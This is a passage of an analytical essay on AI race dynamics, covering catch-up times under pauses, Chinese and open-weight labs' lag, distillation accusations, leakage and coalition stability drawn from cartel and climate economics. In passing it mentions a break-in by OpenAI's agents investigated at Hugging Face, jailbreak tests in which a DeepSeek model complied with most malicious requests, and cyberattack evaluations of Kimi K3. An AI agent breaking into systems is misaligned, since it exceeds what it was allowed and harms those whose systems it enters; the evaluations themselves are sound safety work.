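Astral Codex Ten's estimate of a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power falls between the second and third rows. If Chinese labs use their chips about as well as American ones do, and devote a similar share to research, their catch-up time in the model is roughly eight or nine months. That is longer than the six-month lead but shorter than a year-long pause. An American competitor with similar computing power belongs near the bottom of the table, which is another reason a single lab has less room to pause than the American labs have together.

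Uncertainty about the size of the lead matters as much. If the catch-up time is a year, the constant-speed version of the model implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress when the lead is four months, and 58 percent when it is eight. Measurements of how much real followers learn from leaders would narrow this range. Without them, calculation can't settle the second premise, that outsiders will catch up before restraint has achieved its purpose.

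Governments could also try to lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security around algorithms, lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which represents restrictions on hardware, lengthens it to 13.5. Gan doesn't model what either measure would cost or whether it is feasible.

### Slowing down without stopping

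Lab A and lab B could also slow down instead of halting. Under the month-for-month rule, moving at half speed would only double the time before lab C caught up. Under Gan's equation, they might never lose the lead, because a follower close behind the leader gains almost nothing from diffusion and can pass only if its own research is faster than the leader's slowed research.

If the leader in the simplified case drops to half its starting speed, or about 0.0062 a month, the gap shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.0585 to about 0.045. It stays there because the leader's progress then equals the follower's own research plus what the follower still gains from diffusion.

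In the full calibration, the leader could cut the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent without ever being passed. At 0.5 percent, with a quarter of its computing power on safety, it loses the lead after about 20 months. The 0.9 percent threshold is low because the follower's own research is so weak. If that research matched a tenth of the leader's computing power, the threshold would be 5 percent under the same formula.

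A leader near the threshold is barely ahead, so it would have almost no time to react if the follower sped up. It would also take nearly four years to finish what it could have done in 18 months.

In the equation, when the leader slows down, the follower slows down too, because the diffusion term shrinks. The commentary *America First* calls this plausible for open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appears to draw on American models.

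### Why waiting makes catching up easier

Chips keep accumulating during a pause even if nobody uses them to build better models. The 12-month figure already includes this growth for a follower that never stopped. If the follower also pauses, the gap stays the same until it restarts. If it restarts after a year, it has four times the computing power it had before and catches the still-halted leader in 8.6 months. If it restarts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months.

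Gan mainly considers a country that signs an agreement and restarts in secret. Inspectors have less and less time to detect this, so deterring it takes more monitoring each year, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to its members. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

The shrinking catch-up time matters even when everyone is honest. A country might pause for two years and then openly withdraw, becoming an outsider with far more computing power than it had when it joined. The members still paused would have less than half as much time to respond as they had at the beginning.

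The leader also accumulates chips, which helps it recover. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes it after a year, but then has nobody to learn from and progresses slowly on its own research. It is only about a fifth of the way up the scale when the leader restarts, and the leader overtakes it and finishes at month 39.6. The follower's two years of superiority might still be decisive if that is enough to win a war or steal the leader's models, but not if only the final milestone matters.

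### Whether a year is long enough

An extra year is useful only if the signatories can do enough safety work in it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this question using a fixed limit on delay instead of an actual rival. In the paper, a lab must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

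Without any protection, the final model in that scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the lab put all its computing power into safety, this would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity. The lab has 30 months, the 18 it would have needed anyway plus the 12 of permitted delay. It could therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. With 4.4 months of permitted delay instead of 12, safety research would have to be at least about 77 percent as productive as assumed.

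Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the ratio is more useful than the number of months. The ratio shows that shortening the catch-up time from a year to a few months makes the task harder but not necessarily impossible.

If safety research is productive enough, a lab can meet both limits by doing that research first and developing afterwards. A lab that starts development a year late has four times the computing power, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, Gan calculates an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The fixed limit on delay does not account for the extra chips a rival would also have by then.

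### Rules that protect the leader and endanger everyone

Putting the racing follower back changes which kinds of restraint look sensible. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan compares several domestic rules, most of them based on proposals by the AI Futures Project:

- A risk ceiling makes the leader slow down just enough to keep the monthly danger below a limit.
- A model lag bars the leader from using its newest models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months.
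- Compute floors reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research throughout, leaving little for capability research.
- A pause stops capability research for a year at the start, and the computing power it frees goes either to safety research or to customers.

Catastrophe here means a loss of control over AI or a comparable failure. The probability that the leader's own systems cause one falls from 75 percent to 65 under the ceiling and to 68 under the lag. When the follower's systems are included, catastrophe is more likely under either rule than in an unrestrained race.

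| Rule for the leader | Global chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, both race | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Compute floors, 5% for capability research | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 12-month pause, freed computing power to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| 12-month pause, freed computing power to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |

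The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding. The ceiling and the lag do badly because they slow the leader only a little early on and a lot near the top of the scale, where most of the danger is. The leader then spends many months there, and the follower catches up with equally dangerous systems and less knowledge of how to control them, since Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, while the pause puts it at the beginning, when models are less capable.

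This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's own view that slowing down late is most valuable, because that is when the risk is greatest and AI systems can help most with safety research. But the project concedes that if protection against theft and distillation is weak, it may be better to spend more time at lower levels of capability, where competitors have less to take. Gan's scenario is close to that exception, because the follower gets most of its progress from the leader. The case for slowing down late would be stronger with good security.

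Comparing the two pauses also shows that a halt achieves little by itself. The chance of catastrophe falls by nine percentage points if the freed computing power goes to customers, and by 51 if it goes to safety research. The best time to start a pause is less certain. When Gan assumes that the leader needs 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best pause starts after about 15 months instead of immediately, and leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

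### What happens when someone is caught

In Gan's model, the follower always races, even after it has caught up and further progress endangers it too. Fudenberg and Koh let both sides choose whether to race. In the cautious equilibrium of their model, a firm that is behind still races, but the leader may pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the two are level, both may stop, but only if the danger is large enough to make stopping worthwhile and they are not too far beyond what safety research can handle. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. If it does, the race would sometimes end when the outsider catches up, instead of the outsider winning it. The third premise, that being caught does more harm than restraint does good, would then be weaker than Gan's simulations suggest.

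The percentages in the table also rest on an assumption that works in the opposite direction, that whoever reaches the top of the scale first ends the danger from both sides, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. Gan also runs the model without this assumption, so the follower continues to the top after the leader gets there. The chance of catastrophe is then 99 percent if both race and 94 percent if the leader pauses for a year and does safety research. In this version, the leader's staying ahead and its restraint both reduce the risk very little, because the follower eventually builds the same dangerous systems.

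Making the follower safer helps in that case. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the same pause would leave a 62 percent chance of catastrophe. If it kept its slower safety programme but also adopted half of what the leader discovered, the chance would be 47 percent.

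## What Chinese labs, open-weight developers and new entrants could gain

In Gan's model, the time a follower needs to catch up depends on how far behind it is, how much research it can do by itself and how fast it learns from the leader. Analysts have fairly good measurements of how far behind Chinese labs are, rough measurements of their computing power and almost no measurements of how fast they learn from the leader.

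### How far behind Chinese labs are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A new Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached its score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on its release in November 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8, so Moonshot was nearly seven months behind. The margins of error around those two scores overlap, so this estimate is a little less precise than it looks. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

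The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found a similar gap in spring 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). The model was the most capable Chinese one the centre had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. It came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects. It beat both in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk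 of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and probably six, and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

Other estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed models, which customers can use only through a service that the developer controls. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months at the start of 2025.

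| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3 and the closed frontier, July 2026 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent. A few percent can take months to gain, even if it sounds negligible. On Epoch's index, the four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to eight points, or roughly 5 percent of a leading model's score.

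The gap also varies by skill, and it is wide for at least one dangerous skill, cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested how well models could write attacks exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never achieved the most severe result, which lets the attacker run any code, while the strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, although K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. An agreement about dangerous capabilities should rely more on results like these than on how well K3 builds web pages.

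All these figures compare models that were public or about to be released. At the end of July, OpenAI was holding back a more capable family of models called Astra, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The real American lead was therefore longer than the measured one, unless Chinese labs had equally advanced unreleased models.

### The compute gap

American labs have far more computing power than Chinese labs, but the size of the advantage depends on what one counts. One analysis, which Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites, added up the processing performance of all the chips that each manufacturer plans to make. It found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This overstates the Chinese shortage, because Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips that they import, smuggle or rent abroad. But it also leaves out the chips that Google and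 Amazon make for themselves, which widen the gap.

Estimates of access are meant to correct for this. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Astral Codex Ten's similar ratio of ten to one implied a catch-up time of about eight or nine months in Gan's model.

Individual training runs also differ widely in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking. It estimates, more speculatively, that GPT-5 used about 16 times as many and xAI's Grok 4 about 120 times as many. Yet K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, scored only about two points lower. Moonshot must have used its chips much more efficiently, learned a great deal from other labs, or both.

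A shortage of chips also limits what a lab can sell. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not serve the demand (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). The shortage may get worse because, since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but people familiar with its plans expect that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

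### What Chinese labs copy and what they invent

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These counts are a poor measure of how much the labs depended on Claude, because a small number of well-chosen questions may be more useful than millions of routine ones. Anthropic could see what the labs asked, but not how much the answers improved their models.

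Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, broadened the accusation in September. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six firms, including Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to the agencies, the firms have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, partly through shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of proxies that hide where requests come from. The agencies consider distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. China's foreign ministry called the charges groundless (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

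Each side has an interest in its version of events. Anthropic wants Washington to restrict distillation and chip sales, and Beijing wants credit for its own engineers. Evidence from inside China supports at least part of the accusation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training on the output of American models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

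The best evidence that Chinese labs depend on distilling American models is a delay at Z.AI. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, and a source told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. One anonymous source on one delayed model is weak evidence about a whole country, however. Z.AI also still managed to release GLM-5.4 on 23 November, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

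Chinese labs have made discoveries of their own, some of which save computing power. Language models use a mechanism called attention to work out how the pieces of a text relate to each other, and the computing power this takes rises steeply as the text gets longer. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found algorithms that reduce it by an order of magnitude. He thinks they looked harder than American labs did because they had fewer chips.

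Chinese labs also learn from one another. *两个广东人的五次撞车，撞出最强开源双雄的底气？* (Dong, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 as essentially larger versions of DeepSeek V3. Two DeepSeek papers from January 2026 then drew on Moonshot's published work on attention and training methods.

### Whether they would slow down if American labs did

*America First* argues that if Chinese progress depends on American models, American labs might slow the whole field by slowing themselves. It also points out a tension in the usual case against a slowdown. Some people who fear that China would overtake a cautious United States also say that China's progress comes from copying. A lab that could only copy would catch up with a leader that had stopped, but could not pass it.

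The essay also suggests that American companies could delay new public models while continuing their research internally. Chinese labs would then have less to copy, and the United States would keep its lead. The delay would help with dangers that come from releasing a model, such as criminals using it to break into networks, but it would do little about an AI that escapes control inside the lab training it.

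*America First* admits that its argument is speculative and raises the question of how much of any new model from outside the United States derives from the public capabilities of American models. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask a similar question about how the gap between Chinese and American models would look if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. The American contribution includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise), espionage, returning staff and the use of American models as research assistants.

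A halt in American training would cut off little of this at first. Smuggled chips would keep working. A halted lab would presumably still sell its existing products, so Chinese engineers could continue to use American models in their research and distill them. A follower seven months behind would still have seven months of American progress to absorb before the lack of anything newer mattered.

Learning among Chinese labs is another problem for the argument. In Gan's equation, all diffusion comes from the leader and fades as the gap closes. But DeepSeek would keep learning from Moonshot even after both had caught up with the American labs. If much of the diffusion that the model attributes to the leader comes from other Chinese labs, the catch-up time is shorter than 12 months.

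Chinese labs might also adapt. The security agencies say that distillation makes development faster and cheaper, so even a lab that could manage without it has reason to use it. Without access to new American models, such a lab would put more of its staff and chips into original research. It would probably lose some speed, as Z.AI apparently did, but its current use of distillation doesn't show how much.

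This evidence supports a modest version of the argument, in which Chinese labs would slow down as they approached a halted frontier but would not stop there. That slowdown would still give useful protection to American labs that paused together for a few months, but it would be a weak basis for a pause of several years.

### Whether Chinese labs would join

A Chinese lab that stayed outside an American halt would get the usual benefits of free riding and a chance to reach the frontier first. Joining a simple freeze would mean agreeing to stay behind. *America First* mentions that Chinese leaders have already publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI, and a freeze that preserved the American lead would be an obvious example.

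Other terms might suit them better, such as a cap on the size of training runs. If the cap were set just below what the largest American labs can manage, it would barely restrict a Chinese lab while that lab lacked the chips to reach it. It would also give the Chinese lab time to catch up, so American labs would like it less.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes a domestic safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The companies promised to test their models for severe dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about what their models can do. DeepSeek signed this pledge, though it signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the European code.

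Their practice has been weaker than the pledge. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests.

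In September 2026, ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reported that both governments were expressing concern about the risks of AI, though expressing concern is not the same as offering to limit anything. Anthropic also sees growing worry about safety among researchers in China's labs and policy circles, and thinks talks would go best if the United States had a large lead. A government that expects to fall far behind might well prefer to negotiate before it does.

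China has so many capable labs that Beijing's position matters more than any one company's. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens of capable Chinese developers. If Moonshot alone signed an agreement, it would give DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI an opportunity, just as Anthropic would give OpenAI one by signing alone.

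### Open-weight developers

Many of the same Chinese labs are also open-weight developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, and American companies that run models for paying customers, including Fireworks AI and Together AI, quickly began to offer the model, according to Zimubang's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). Moonshot's shortage of chips therefore limits its subscriptions much more than it limits the use of K3.

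American businesses already rely on Chinese open models for some work. A co-founder of Larridin, a company that measures how firms use AI, told Osmonbekov that models from Z.AI and Moonshot handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Users care about control as well as price. When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safety restrictions stopped some closed models from helping. Its staff instead ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions, according to Zimubang.

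An open-weight developer would earn less from others' restraint than a closed rival would, since much of the new business would go to the companies that host the model. But open-weight developers can almost completely undo a decision to withhold a model once they release one that is equally capable. Suppose the signatories withhold models that are good at breaking into networks until they have built better defences. If open-weight models reach the same level four to seven months later, the signatories have only that long to build those defences. Anthropic's pause on releasing new models has the same time limit.

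A company that keeps its weights private can block a user or a region, or withdraw the model. Moonshot cannot do any of this to copies of K3 that other people hold, and those people can also remove any safeguards it built in.

An agreement can still influence what happens next if it distinguishes between developers, hosting companies and private users. Moonshot could sign a promise to test its next model before publishing it, to delay publication, or to keep the weights private. Fireworks AI and Together AI are identifiable firms that could agree to stop serving a model, or obey an order to do so. A private user with a copy on their own hardware could not realistically be a party to an agreement.

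For now, few private users can run the largest models. Even when heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a desktop computer. A published model also does not become more capable unless somebody trains it further or builds better software around it. The existing copies give outsiders a minimum level of capability, but a developer would still need a large supply of chips to reach the frontier.

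It is uncertain whether open-weight developers would accept limits on new releases. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models private, but two months later Moonshot published its best model. Many American companies would also object. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among 25 companies and organisations that asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models too early, according to Zimubang. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed within days, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. A ban on publishing powerful weights could therefore lose American signatories before anyone proposed it to a Chinese lab.

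### New entrants

A start-up that wants to reach the frontier needs money, chips and people who know how to train large models. These people often come from the leading labs, and investors follow them. Humans&, with its $480 million, is one example. Another is Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Reuters reported in July 2025 that it had raised about $2 billion that year. That is less than 1 percent of the $285.9 billion of American private investment in AI that The Next Web reports.

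xAI showed how quickly a well-funded newcomer can build a frontier model, though such funding does not guarantee one. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and by February 2025 it had announced Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took about 17 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. DeepSeek rose with far less money and received almost no public attention until early 2025.

Training a model of a given quality also keeps taking less computation. In March 2025, a new version of DeepSeek-V3 scored about 11 points higher on Epoch's index than GPT-4 had two years earlier, with about a sixth of the training computation. The computation needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore fell by a factor of at least two and a half a year. Some of this reduction may have come from the leaders, since the American agencies say DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of American models.

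Falling training costs do not help newcomers much while the frontier keeps moving, because the model they have to match is also getting more expensive. If the signatories halted, that model would stay the same while the cost of matching it fell. Suppose the best model costs $1 billion to train on the day they stop. If costs keep falling by a factor of 2.5 each year, an equally good model would cost $400 million a year later and $160 million the year after that. The money Humans& raised would have paid for the $400 million model but not the original. These figures leave out failed experiments, data and salaries, which can easily exceed the cost of the final training run. They also assume that someone keeps finding cheaper methods while the leading labs are stopped.

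New entrants would also gain staff from a halt. Researchers whose employers had given up capability work could stay and work on safety, but some would prefer to continue it elsewhere, and investors would have a reason to pay them to do so. But founders who come from the leading labs often share those labs' worries. Schulman signed Pacing the Frontier, and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. Many existing start-ups might join an agreement if asked, but a long halt would make it easier to start new companies, which nobody could have asked in advance.

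### Leakage

Economists who study climate policy call this kind of problem leakage. If some countries cut their emissions, factories may move to countries that have not, or fuel may become cheaper and people elsewhere may burn more of it. The same arithmetic applies to AI:

net reduction = signatories' cut × (1 − leakage rate)

The leakage rate is the increase in outsiders' activity divided by the signatories' cut. If signatories do 100 units less capability research and outsiders do 30 units more as a result, the rate is 30 percent and total research falls by 70 units. At 100 percent, total research does not fall. The rate can also be negative. If Chinese labs did 20 units less because they had less to copy, the rate would be minus 20 percent and total research would fall by 120 units.

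One form of leakage is customers moving to developers outside the agreement. A lab that stopped training could still sell its existing models, so its customers would leave gradually as outsiders' models improved. Chinese firms would struggle to serve them, as Moonshot's suspended subscriptions showed. Open-weight models avoid this problem because other companies can host them, but an American host then receives much of the revenue, and less of it funds new research than if it went to the developer.

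Chips could reach outsiders faster, because a lab that halted and cancelled its orders would leave more chips for everybody else, at lower prices. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The new American rule may not have caused the fall in price, but one would expect sellers to look for new clients after a large group of buyers had to withdraw. If American labs withdrew instead, outsiders who were allowed to buy would benefit. Signatories could prevent most of this by keeping their chips and using them for safety research.

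Researchers would mostly move to companies in the same country, and so would investors, because the US and Chinese governments both restrict investment between the two countries. But the leading labs have so much money that a small share of it would transform a competitor. The Next Web puts private investment in Chinese AI at $12.4 billion. If 5 percent of American private AI investment moved to developers outside the agreement, they would receive $14.3 billion, more than the entire Chinese total.

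Estimates of carbon leakage give some idea of how large the total gain might be. Branger and Quirion's *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2014) pooled 25 studies and found typical leakage rates of 5 to 25 percent, with a mean of 14 percent, for climate policies without a charge on imports. At the mean rate, if a coalition cut its emissions by 100 tonnes, emissions elsewhere would rise by 14 tonnes and global emissions would fall by 86. The results depend heavily on assumptions about industry. Babiker's *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (2005) found rates as high as 130 percent, which means the policy raises global emissions, in a model where energy-intensive industries could relocate and large producers had an advantage over small ones.

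A similar calculation for AI would lack most of its inputs. Economists can count tonnes of carbon dioxide and fit their models to decades of trade and energy data. AI research has no comparable unit, no group of leading labs has ever stopped for long enough to show how others respond, and nobody has the measure of dependence that *America First* calls for. It is also unclear whether the leakage rate would be positive or negative. It could be high, because AI development favours large producers, as in Babiker's high-leakage case, and its most valuable inputs, staff and software, move more easily than steelworks. But in the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down themselves, which is negative leakage.

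A leakage rate would also be less informative for AI than for the climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas the danger from AI research depends on who does it and how advanced it is. The signatories might still have time to finish their safety work if 60 percent of their cut leaked to dozens of small firms two years behind the frontier, but might not if 14 percent leaked to a single careless lab three months behind.

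## Why voluntary coalitions tend to stay small

A developer may stay outside an agreement to free ride, even if the leakage rate is zero. Economists studied this problem first in price cartels and then in environmental treaties. They usually find that only two or three identical parties will stay in a voluntary agreement, however many could join.

### From cartels to climate treaties

In a price cartel, several firms agree to produce less so that the price rises. Firms outside the cartel also get the higher price, and they can sell as much as they like. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) showed that if all firms have the same costs, an outsider always earns more than a member. It quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

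The outsiders' higher profits do not necessarily break up the cartel, because a firm that leaves also changes the price. With one member fewer, the cartel raises the price by less, and the firm that left may earn less than it did before. d'Aspremont and colleagues therefore defined a stable cartel by two conditions:

- Internal stability means that no member would earn more by leaving while the others stayed.
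- External stability means that no outsider would earn more by joining.

Economists have proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. In their numerical example, three is the only stable cartel size in any industry with at least four firms. With ten firms, a cartel of three raises the price by only about 2 percent. No cartel is stable in an industry with so many firms that one departure has no effect on the price.

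Countries deciding whether to cut pollution face the same temptation, since cleaner air benefits even those that don't. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco) models countries that each decide whether to coordinate their emissions, and finds that only a small number would. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. It reaches the same conclusion in a second model, where countries meet repeatedly but cannot rely on punishments they would all later prefer to drop. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and puts the typical result of the two founding papers at two or three signatories.

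### Ten identical developers

A small example shows where the number three comes from. Suppose that ten identical AI developers each choose an amount of restraint, q, and receive

b × (total restraint of all ten) − c × q²/2

Here b is what each developer gains when any of the ten holds back by one more unit, for instance because a disaster becomes less likely. The parameter c sets how fast the cost of holding back rises with q. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, use the same function for countries that cut emissions.

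An outsider considers only its own payoff. One more unit of restraint adds b to that payoff and subtracts cq, so the outsider stops at q = b/c. Signatories choose what is best for the group. With m signatories, one more unit from any of them adds mb to the group's payoff and subtracts cq, so each goes up to q = mb/c. The table gives restraint in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c.

| Signatories | Restraint by each signatory | Payoff of a signatory | Payoff of an outsider | What a signatory would gain by leaving |
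|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

A full agreement would give each of the ten developers a payoff of 50 instead of 9.5. But a developer that left while the other nine stayed would get 81.5. Developers would keep leaving until three signatories remained. Each of those three gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so none has a reason to leave.

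The coalition stops growing at three signatories because a fourth developer would lose by joining. If it joined, the three existing signatories would each restrain by four units instead of three, and it would restrain by four instead of one. Total restraint would rise by six units, which is worth six to the newcomer, but its own costs would rise by 7.5, from 0.5 to 8, leaving it 1.5 worse off. The third signatory breaks even, since joining brings it a benefit of four and an added cost of four.

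A signatory gains (m − 1)(m − 3)/2 by leaving a coalition of m. This is negative for two signatories, zero for three and positive for any larger number. The total number of developers does not appear in the formula, so three is the largest stable coalition whether there are ten developers or a hundred. The values of b and c do not affect this limit either. If the danger doubled, every developer would exercise twice as much restraint, but a fourth would still refuse to join. A coalition of two is also stable if the third developer, who is indifferent to joining, stays out, but Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent party joins.

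Three signatories achieve little. They raise total restraint from 10 units to 16, when 100 would be best for the group, and raise the ten developers' combined payoff by 48, out of a possible gain of 405. Leakage does not cause this shortfall, since each outsider in the example restrains by one unit whatever the signatories do.

### Looking further ahead, or asking for less

The two stability conditions assume that a developer thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. A more far-sighted developer would consider how the others would respond. Suppose that eight have signed and one considers leaving. If it left, others would follow until five remained. The first to leave would then get 29.5, less than the 34 it gets as one of eight, so it stays. By the same reasoning, coalitions of three, five and eight can all last in the example, though the full ten cannot. Grabisch and colleagues credit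 Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis with working out the conditions for far-sighted stability. The prediction that coalitions stay small therefore depends partly on how far ahead developers look, and on whether they trust each other to look equally far.

A developer would be even less willing to leave if one departure ended the whole agreement. It would get 50 by staying and 9.5 by leaving, so all ten would stay. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) objects to climate models that rely on this threat, because carrying it out would hurt those who made it. In the example, the nine remaining developers would get 41.5 each by continuing the agreement and only 9.5 by ending it. A minimum-participation clause is meant to make the threat credible by writing it into the agreement.

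Asking for less restraint can also enlarge the coalition. Suppose each signatory counts only half of the benefit its restraint brings to the others. It then restrains less at any given coalition size, and five developers can form a stable coalition instead of three. If signatories count two-ninths of the benefit, all ten developers will sign. Each signatory restrains by three units in all three cases, so total restraint is 16 when signatories count the full benefit, 20 when they count half and 30 when they count two-ninths. In the last case every developer gets 25.5, which is about half of what it would get if all ten signed and counted the full benefit, but much more than it gets when only three do. For AI, this is an argument for starting with measures that most developers can accept.

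A coalition with many signatories can still achieve very little. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* examines cost curves for which large coalitions are stable even though the signatories do what is best for the group. A country joins only if its joining makes the existing members cut their emissions much more, so a large coalition is possible only if those cuts start near zero. In one case with 100 countries, 23 sign, and the 23rd multiplies each member's cuts by 130. Even then, the cuts are a tiny fraction of what a full agreement would require.

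### Adding rivalry

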